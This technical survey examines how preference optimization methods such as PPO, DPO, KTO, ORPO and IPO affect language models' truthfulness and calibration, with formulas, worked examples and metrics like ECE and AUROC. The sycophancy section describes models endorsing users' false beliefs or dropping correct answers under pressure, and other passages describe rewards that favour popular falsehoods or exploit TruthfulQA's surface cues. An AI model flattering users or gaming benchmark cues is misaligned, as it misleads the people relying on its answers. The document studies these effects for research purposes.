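# Do preference optimization algorithms differ in their effects on truthfulness and calibration?

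## The training methods and the outcomes they are compared on

Preference optimization is a stage in the training of language models. A developer collects judgments about which of several responses is better, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the better kind of response becomes more likely. Several algorithms do this job, with quite different machinery. The plain question about them is whether the machinery matters for truth. If two models learn from the same preferences by different algorithms, does one end up more truthful than the other, or better calibrated? (A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: answers it holds with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.)

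Comparisons of preference optimization algorithms can easily go wrong because people use "algorithm" to mean a loss function together with a particular source of labels, and "truthful" to cover half a dozen measurements that do not rise and fall together.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, so it will continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three steps that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Most later methods follow these steps or shorten the process.

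The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors. The team first trained GPT-3 by maximum likelihood to imitate example responses to about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses from best to worst. Each ranking contains between six and 36 preference pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response. The team used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, to score any response. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the SFT model to write responses that the reward model scored higher, using about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels.

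So in the last step, the final model could learn about truth only from a reward model trained to imitate the contractors' rankings, not from the contractors' direct corrections.

### The losses

For all the methods, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response. In a preference pair, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to $y$ given $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how close training keeps the model to the reference.

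Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with the reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for that network's own parameters. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a labeler's chance of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards: it equals $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73%. Fitting the reward model means minimizing

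$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)\right].$$

The language model then generates responses of its own, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the trained and reference models agree and grows as they diverge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without the penalty the trained model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

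Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that usually does the maximizing. It works token by token, on the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older version that wrote the sample. The advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, estimates how much better the token turned out than expected, usually using another network called a value function. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, clipping stops the objective from rising once the probability of a token with positive advantage passes 1.2 times its old value. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping because unconstrained maximization would make each update too large.

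PPO therefore limits both the size of a single update, through clipping, and the total distance from the SFT model, through the KL penalty. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in ordinary next-token training on pretraining text to limit drops in performance on public benchmarks. A released "PPO model" may have been trained with several such additions.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from a piece of algebra. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective above, whose ideal solution has a known form:

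$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one, and nobody can afford to compute it. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\left(\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z(x)\right)$, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. With $r_\theta(x,y)$ as short for the log-ratio $\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, which measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability, the loss is

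$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,r_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right].$$

At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on a pair is 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. The loss falls by the same amount if the chosen response drops to half of its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

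DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, so the two methods have the same ideal solution under the derivation's assumptions. If the choice between them changes a model's truthfulness, the difference must come from the ways real training falls short of that ideal, such as limited data, imperfect reward models and responses from different sources.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) does without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their starting point from prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Each training example is a single response with a label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss is

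$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\right],$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\left(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\right)&\text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\left(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\right)&\text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

In this formula $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of example counts (both are 1 by default), and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference. Sampling to compute it would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative result with zero. The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so examples with extreme values of $r_\theta$ hardly affect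 training. This protects the model against mislabeled examples, but it also causes KTO to ignore some examples that are correct but hard.

Most public datasets come as pairs, so researchers usually run KTO on them by splitting each pair and labeling the chosen response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves call this assumption naive. It means that when both responses to a factual question are false, the less bad one is still labeled desirable.

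Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) folds the preference step into SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, had noticed that imitating the chosen responses also makes the rejected ones more likely, since both are fluent text on the same subject and plain SFT has no term that pushes anything down. They added one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w|x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l|x)}\right)\right],\qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y|x)=\frac{P_\theta(y|x)}{1-P_\theta(y|x)}.$$

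$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen response, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preference term. Hong and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. $P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, not their product. For a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, $P_\theta$ is 0.6 and the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The loss doesn't use a reference model, so only the SFT term keeps the model near sensible text.

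*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys these methods and several related ones. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logarithm with a squared error, so training aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses instead of an ever larger one. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) resembles PPO but has no value function, because it samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation.

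| Method | What it learns from | Separate reward model | Reference model | Fresh samples in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Pairs for the reward model, then prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Pairs | No | Yes | No |
| KTO | Single responses, good or bad | No | Yes | No |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | No | No |
| IPO | Pairs | No | Yes | No |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | No | No |
| GRPO | Prompts and a source of rewards | Reward model or automatic check | Yes | Yes |

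The source of the training responses, shown in the last column, deserves more attention than it gets. PPO trains the model on its own current responses, including its mistakes, while standard DPO uses a fixed collection that another model, or an earlier version of the same model, may have written. A comparison of PPO with DPO therefore normally changes both the loss and the source of the responses, though the two can be varied separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a version of PPO on a fixed dataset, with rewards of plus one and minus one in place of a reward model. Raheja and Pochhi describe iterative DPO, which alternates between collecting new preferences on the current model's output and running DPO on them.

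### AI feedback is a source of labels

The source of the preferences is separate from the choice of algorithm. A developer can show two responses to a person, or to another language model along with a written rubric, and record which one is picked. Researchers call the use of a model for this AI feedback, and the term also covers data in which an AI model writes the preferred responses itself. Both sources produce datasets in the same format, and none of the formulas above includes a term for who made the labels.

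Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, show that training methods and sources of preference data can be combined freely. They ran PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO on human preference data, for example on summaries of Reddit posts, and on a synthetic dataset. Each synthetic pair labeled a larger teacher model's response as chosen and the original response in the dataset as rejected. DPO and ORPO trained directly on these pairs, KTO trained on the pairs split into single labeled responses, and PPO and GRPO used a reward model trained on the pairs.

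RLHF and RLAIF (reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback) differ in where the preference labels come from, while PPO and DPO differ in the loss. People confuse the two distinctions partly because "RLHF" names the source of its feedback, so they compare it with RLAIF, and sometimes with DPO, as if all three were rival algorithms. Suppose one laboratory trains with PPO on human labels, another trains with DPO on labels from an AI judge, and the DPO model turns out more overconfident. The cause could be the loss, or it could be that the AI judge rates confident prose more highly, and testing the two finished models can't show which.

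### Factual accuracy and truthfulness

To measure factual accuracy, researchers ask questions with known answers and count the share that the model gets right. If the scorer requires an exact match with a list of accepted answers, a correct reply in an unlisted form counts as an error, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) points out. The paper also repeats a distinction between errors of fact, which conflict with what is true, and errors of faithfulness, which conflict with a document that the user supplied. For example, a summary that adds a true detail missing from the original contains an error of faithfulness but not an error of fact.

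"Factuality" in a results table may cover more than accuracy. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) define it for instruction-following as the accuracy and completeness of a response. They measure it by how often a large language model judge rates a response at least as good as a reference answer. A fuller response can therefore score higher than a shorter one that is equally accurate.

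Truthfulness has a narrower meaning in this literature, which comes mostly from one test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). The test has 817 questions across 38 categories, and some people would answer each question falsely because of a misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such an error an imitative falsehood, a false statement that the training text makes likely, so a model that imitates the text better may answer less truthfully. They tried their first questions on GPT-3 and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without that check.

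In the main version of TruthfulQA, the model writes a one-sentence answer to each question, and a human or a specially trained classifier marks it. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so the test also records whether answers are informative. The human participant was truthful on 94% of the questions and both truthful and informative on 87%. For the best model of 2021, the figures were 58% and 21%. Those model figures are now out of date, but the gap between the two rates is still important when reading any TruthfulQA result.

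Many comparisons instead use the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no grader. In its original form, each question came with several true and false reference answers, and the score was the share of probability the model assigned to the true ones. Later evaluations often showed the model all the options and asked it to choose one. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice test without seeing the question, by exploiting patterns in the options. In response, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, from the benchmark's creators, introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question and reported that nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version. This suggests that models had not been exploiting those patterns and that the old scores are probably sound.

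The new version also contains surface cues that help identify the true answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a small statistical classifier to six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging words and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Negation contributed most, presumably because the questions concern misconceptions and the right answer often begins by denying something.

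This matters especially for preference training because it changes a model's style. An algorithm that pushed a model toward denials and caveats could raise its score on the two-choice test without the model getting more facts right. Namjoo and colleagues released a reduced set of 476 pairs on which the six features are close to useless. A gain that also appears on that set would be more convincing.

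Truthfulness also differs from honesty. Testing honesty requires comparing what a model states with what it believes. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to determine a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead.

### Reading a model's confidence

Calibration needs a number for confidence, and there are three common ways to get one out of a language model.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" serves as the confidence in answer B. Free text is harder to interpret, because the probability of a whole sentence reflects both doubt about the fact and the many ways of wording it. Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids this problem. The researcher asks the same question ten times with some randomness switched on, and if seven of the answers mean the same thing, the confidence is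 0.7. This takes ten times the computing and requires a rule for deciding when two wordings are the same answer. The researcher can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to an answer, by how often it repeats that answer across samples, or by the confidence it states in words. These measures can disagree. For example, a model can assign an answer a probability of 0.99, repeat it in all ten samples, and still write "about 80% sure". Preference losses act directly on token probabilities, and they can also affect stated confidence because labelers prefer some wordings to others. A study that measures calibration in one of these ways therefore hasn't measured it in the others. High confidence on any one measure doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, since a model that has learned a popular myth may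 repeat it in all ten samples.

### Scoring calibration

The standard score is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, among predictions with confidence $p$, the share that is correct is also $p$, for every $p$ from 0 to 1. No finite test can check every $p$, so ECE sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

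$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\right|.$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, $n$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}$ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9, and 35 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.7. It gives the other 50 with confidence 0.6, and 30 are right, an accuracy of 0.6. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0=0.10$.

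Wide bins can hide calibration errors. If 40 of the answers at 0.6 had been right, the model would have been underconfident in that group and overconfident in the other, with an ECE of 0.20. But if all 100 answers were put into one bin, average confidence and average accuracy would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be zero. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they come from similar bins and the same kind of confidence.

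AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model in the example has 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, which makes 2,275 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 700 of them and ties in 1,125, so AUROC is 0.555, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

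Changing every 0.9 confidence to 0.7, without changing the answers, reduces ECE to zero. AUROC stays at 0.555 because it depends only on how the answers are ranked, which hasn't changed. Guo and colleagues describe a standard correction of this kind, Platt scaling, which replaces the confidence with $\sigma(az+b)$, where $z$ is the raw score behind the probability. In the example, $a=0.25$ and $b=0.31$ produce almost exactly this change. Platt scaling preserves the ranking as long as $a$ is positive.

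Temperature scaling, a popular and simpler fix, divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this doesn't change accuracy, since the highest-scoring option stays the same. When questions have more than two options, it can slightly change how the questions rank by confidence, so AUROC may change slightly too.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because, if an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, reporting a confidence of $q$ gives an average score of $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which is smallest at $q=p$. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A model that gave a confidence of 0.65 to each of its 100 answers, 65 of which were right, would have an ECE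 of zero, but its confidence would not help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.10 | 0.555 | 0.245 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 (rescaled) | 0 | 0.555 | 0.225 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 (constant) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2275 |

If one algorithm leaves a model with worse ECE but the same AUROC, a developer may be able to correct the damage afterwards by rescaling the model's confidence with one or two constants. If AUROC falls, the confidence carries less information about which answers are right, and rescaling will not restore that information.

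### Sycophancy, hedging and abstention

A model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's false belief or gives up a correct answer under pressure. Researchers test for sycophancy either by including the user's opinion in the question and checking whether accuracy falls, or by objecting after the model answers correctly. The objection must contain no new evidence, because changing an answer for a good reason isn't sycophantic. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then abandons 20 of those answers after a bare "Are you sure?", it has given up a quarter of its correct answers, but an ordinary accuracy test would show only its 80% accuracy.

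Hedging means expressing uncertainty in words while still answering. Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, and evaluators must decide how to score it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual grading rewards guessing. If a right answer gets one point and anything else gets none, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Training a model on this score, or using it to select models, therefore never favors abstaining.

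Whether further training has made a model more factual can depend on which measure a paper reports. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 65 right. After further training, it declines 40 questions and gets 48 of the other 60 right. Its accuracy over all questions has fallen from 65% to 48%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempts has risen from 65% to 80%, and its false statements have fallen from 35 to 12. Developers can adjust this trade-off between answering and declining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does this by adding an adjustable reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from checking the final answer.

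Definitions in this area vary enough to reverse a study's main result. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention as an accurate answer. Its stress test uses 100 TruthfulQA items on which abstaining is always the correct response, so even a true answer counts as a hallucination.

Better results on one outcome can also accompany worse results on another. Guo and colleagues found that a modern image classifier was more accurate than a much shallower one from the 1990s, but worse calibrated. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA more often than GPT-3, but that PPO training lowered its scores on reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD and DROP.

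## What theory predicts about calibration under each objective

Next-token training minimizes the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest loss by giving each continuation a probability equal to its true frequency. Preference losses instead measure how well the model separates responses that labelers liked from responses they didn't. Nothing in that task pushes a model to be 60% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time.

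### Why maximum likelihood tends to calibrate

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a large group of questions, and that answer is right on 60% of them. The model could lower this probability to 0.6 and scale up the probabilities of all its other answers proportionally. Its loss would rise by $\log(0.7/0.6)=0.154$ where the top answer is right and fall by $\log(0.4/0.3)=0.288$ where it is wrong, for an average fall of 0.023. Training that minimizes the loss at all well should already have made such a simple improvement.

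Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They group a model's possible responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and define confidence as the total probability of the likeliest group. They then consider adjustments that assign a number $\tau$ between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence, multiply the probability of every response in the top group by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. A model is locally loss-optimal if no such adjustment lowers its expected log loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if it is locally loss-optimal.

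A short calculation shows why. Among questions that the model answers with confidence $c$, let $a$ be the share on which the top answer is right. The adjustment changes the average loss on these questions by

$$\Delta(\tau)=\log\left(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\right)-a\tau.$$

The slope of this curve at $\tau=0$ is $c-a$. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small step in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the loss is at its minimum, because the curve is convex. With $c=0.7$ and $a=0.6$, the loss is lowest at $\tau=-0.44$, which reduces confidence to 0.6.

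The theorem alone doesn't show that real models are calibrated. That conclusion also requires that base models have already made every easily learned improvement, and that these particular adjustments are easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues call the full argument a conjectured mechanism. For the first assumption, they cite an earlier proof about neural networks in general, which shows that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then after the loss is minimized over somewhat larger networks, those adjustments can't reduce it further.

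It is harder to say whether the adjustments are easy, because a language model writes one token at a time. To become less confident in "Paris", it has to change its first token probabilities, which requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up at "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment if it has these running estimates, but not that training would find the circuit. They hypothesize that a base model will be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct one. This condition plausibly holds for trivia but fails for long math problems, where the model can't predict its final answer before working through the steps. Even a base model may therefore be miscalibrated when it reasons at length.

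SFT also minimizes log loss, so the argument covers it, at least on questions that resemble its training data. The argument doesn't cover PPO, DPO or RLVR, so it neither predicts nor rules out calibration after them. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a DPO model was worse calibrated than the SFT model it was trained from. The argument also doesn't cover TruthfulQA, because a model that matched its training text perfectly would assign high probability to many of the myths in the test.

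### What the ideal RLHF model does to confidence

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, the formula from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

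The denominator on the right isn't a probability distribution, but dividing it by its sum $Z$ makes it one. Call the result $\pi^*$. The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$. The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$,

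$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

Ideal RLHF therefore adds the reward gap, divided by $\beta$, to the model's log-odds. Truth affects this adjustment only to the extent that the reward tracks it. Trained models match this formula only roughly, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) explicitly treats it as a simplifying assumption.

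On a set of questions with two possible answers each, a calibrated base model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 is right 60% of the time. If the reward gives one extra point to the top answer, right or wrong, perhaps because labelers prefer the familiar answer, the odds of that answer rise from 1.5 to $1.5\times e^{1/\beta}$. Confidence rises to 0.80 at $\beta=1$ and above 0.999 at $\beta=0.1$. The top answer hasn't changed, so accuracy is still 60%, and ECE rises from zero to 0.20 and 0.40, respectively.

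| Reward | Confidence at β = 10 | at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both answers | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| One point for the top answer, right or wrong | 0.624 | 0.803 | above 0.999 |
| One point for a correct answer | 0.605 | 0.647 | 0.917 |

If the reward is the same for both answers, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ cancels and calibration is unchanged at every $\beta$. A reward that varies with wording can also change the model's style a great deal without changing either answer's total probability, as long as the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over each answer's wordings, weighted by the reference model, is the same for both answers. A bonus for polite phrasing meets this condition if both answers are equally easy to phrase politely, but a bonus for short, firm sentences may not if one answer needs a qualification to be accurate.

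The last row of the table is less obvious. Suppose the model can't tell the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, so it can learn only the average reward. Its top answer earns 0.6 points on average and the other answer 0.4. This gap of 0.2 pushes confidence up, because a model that earns points only for correct answers does best by always giving the likeliest one. Doing so also raises its score on tests that sample one answer per question. The base model is right 52% of the time on such tests ($0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4$), while a model that always gives its top answer is right 60% of the time. A reward for correctness can therefore raise measured accuracy while making the model badly calibrated, even if the model learns no new facts.

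Preference optimization doesn't necessarily make a model overconfident. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that whether the optimum is too concentrated depends on the reward, the reference model and the target. For example, a base model that gave its top answer a probability of 0.5 but was right 60% of the time would become calibrated if training added 0.41 to that answer's log-odds.

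Rewards can also change which answer is most likely. Answer $b$ becomes more likely than answer $a$ when its reward advantage exceeds $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(b))$. If the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to $a$ and 0.4 to $b$, the required advantage is 0.41 points with $\beta=1$ but only 0.04 with $\beta=0.1$. With a weak penalty, a slight bonus for a popular falsehood, or for whatever the user already believes, is enough to make it more likely than a true answer that the reference model favors only modestly.

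### Preference collapse and preference matching

In RLHF the reward comes from labelers, who disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the ideal RLHF model at $\beta=1$ gives A a probability of 0.60, which matches its share among labelers. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives A 0.98. If the reference model already gave A 0.60, the result is 0.69 even at $\beta=1$, because the objective adds the reward gap to the reference model's log-odds for A.

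As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The distortion comes from the objective, and better reward modeling wouldn't help because the reward in the example is already exactly right. Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with a regularizer chosen so that the best model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{r}$. In its simplest form, the regularizer is a bonus of $-\log\pi(y)$ for each response, which rewards the model for spreading its probability. The model then gives A 60% and B 40%, whatever probabilities the reference model gave them.

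However, a model that matches labelers' preferences can still be miscalibrated. If 100 labelers each think A has a 60% chance of being true and are asked to pick the better answer, all of them will pick A, and a model that matched their preferences would always answer A. The comparison discards the labelers' uncertainty before any algorithm runs. Preference matching keeps minority opinions from disappearing, which is useful for questions of taste. On questions of fact, it would produce calibrated confidence only if the share of labelers who chose an answer happened to equal its chance of being true.

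### How much a KL penalty protects

A strong KL penalty should limit the harm, and the theory puts a number on it. The ideal model must score at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. So its penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, can't exceed its gain in average reward, $\Delta r$. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) combines this with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating KL divergence to differences in probability, to argue that preference training leaves a model's stored knowledge mostly intact. The same two steps bound the change in confidence. For any answer $A$,

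$$\left|\pi^*(A)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\right|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}\le\sqrt{\frac{\Delta r}{2\beta}}.$$

With one point for the top answer and $\beta=10$, the bound is 0.034 and the actual rise in confidence is 0.024. At $\beta=1$, the bound is 0.32 and the actual rise is 0.20. At $\beta=0.1$, the bound is 1.4, which is useless because no probability can change by more than 1.

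Even in the useful cases, $\beta$ can't be interpreted without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and GRPO's normalization changes the scale from prompt to prompt. The KL divergence also covers the whole response. In a response of 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2, at which point the bound no longer limits the change in confidence. That divergence may come from changes in tone and formatting or from the one token that matters for calibration, and the total doesn't distinguish the two.

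Keeping a model's KL divergence from the reference model small enough to guarantee calibration also limits how much the model can improve at whatever the reward measures. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the gain in average reward by $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma^2$ describes the spread of rewards under the reference model.

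### DPO with pairs that always go one way

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, even when preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal model if some finite reward fits the data best. Under that condition, everything above about the RLHF optimum also holds for DPO.

That condition often doesn't hold. Suppose labelers compare one pair of answers many times and choose $y_w$ in a share $p$ of cases. The DPO loss is lowest when its margin, $\beta r_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta r_\theta(x,y_l)$, equals $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is 1.39 for $p=0.8$ and 4.60 for $p=0.99$. For $p=1$ there is no finite optimum. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and in the limit the model gives $y_l$ zero probability however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty effectively vanishes. A pair with a single label always has an observed $p$ of 1, even if one labeler in five would have disagreed.

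IPO was designed to fix this. It trains the difference between the two log-ratios toward $1/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. In the running example, with a base confidence of 0.6 and unanimous preference for the top answer, DPO raises confidence to 1 at every $\beta$. IPO raises it to 0.61 for $\beta=10$, 0.71 for $\beta=1$ and 0.996 for $\beta=0.1$, so the developer can control the distortion by choosing $\beta$, but IPO does not remove it.

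Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this on toy problems. In one, they compared each pair of three possible answers once and trained for 18,000 steps. DPO converged on a single answer at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong. They left tests on language models to later work.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, because its reward model trains on the same one-sided pairs and the best-fitting reward gap for them is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that developers regularize the reward model in practice, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. DPO skips the reward model and loses this accidental protection. Stopping training early helps, but Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's link to the KL constraint holds only at the optimum and doesn't restrain the model before it gets there.

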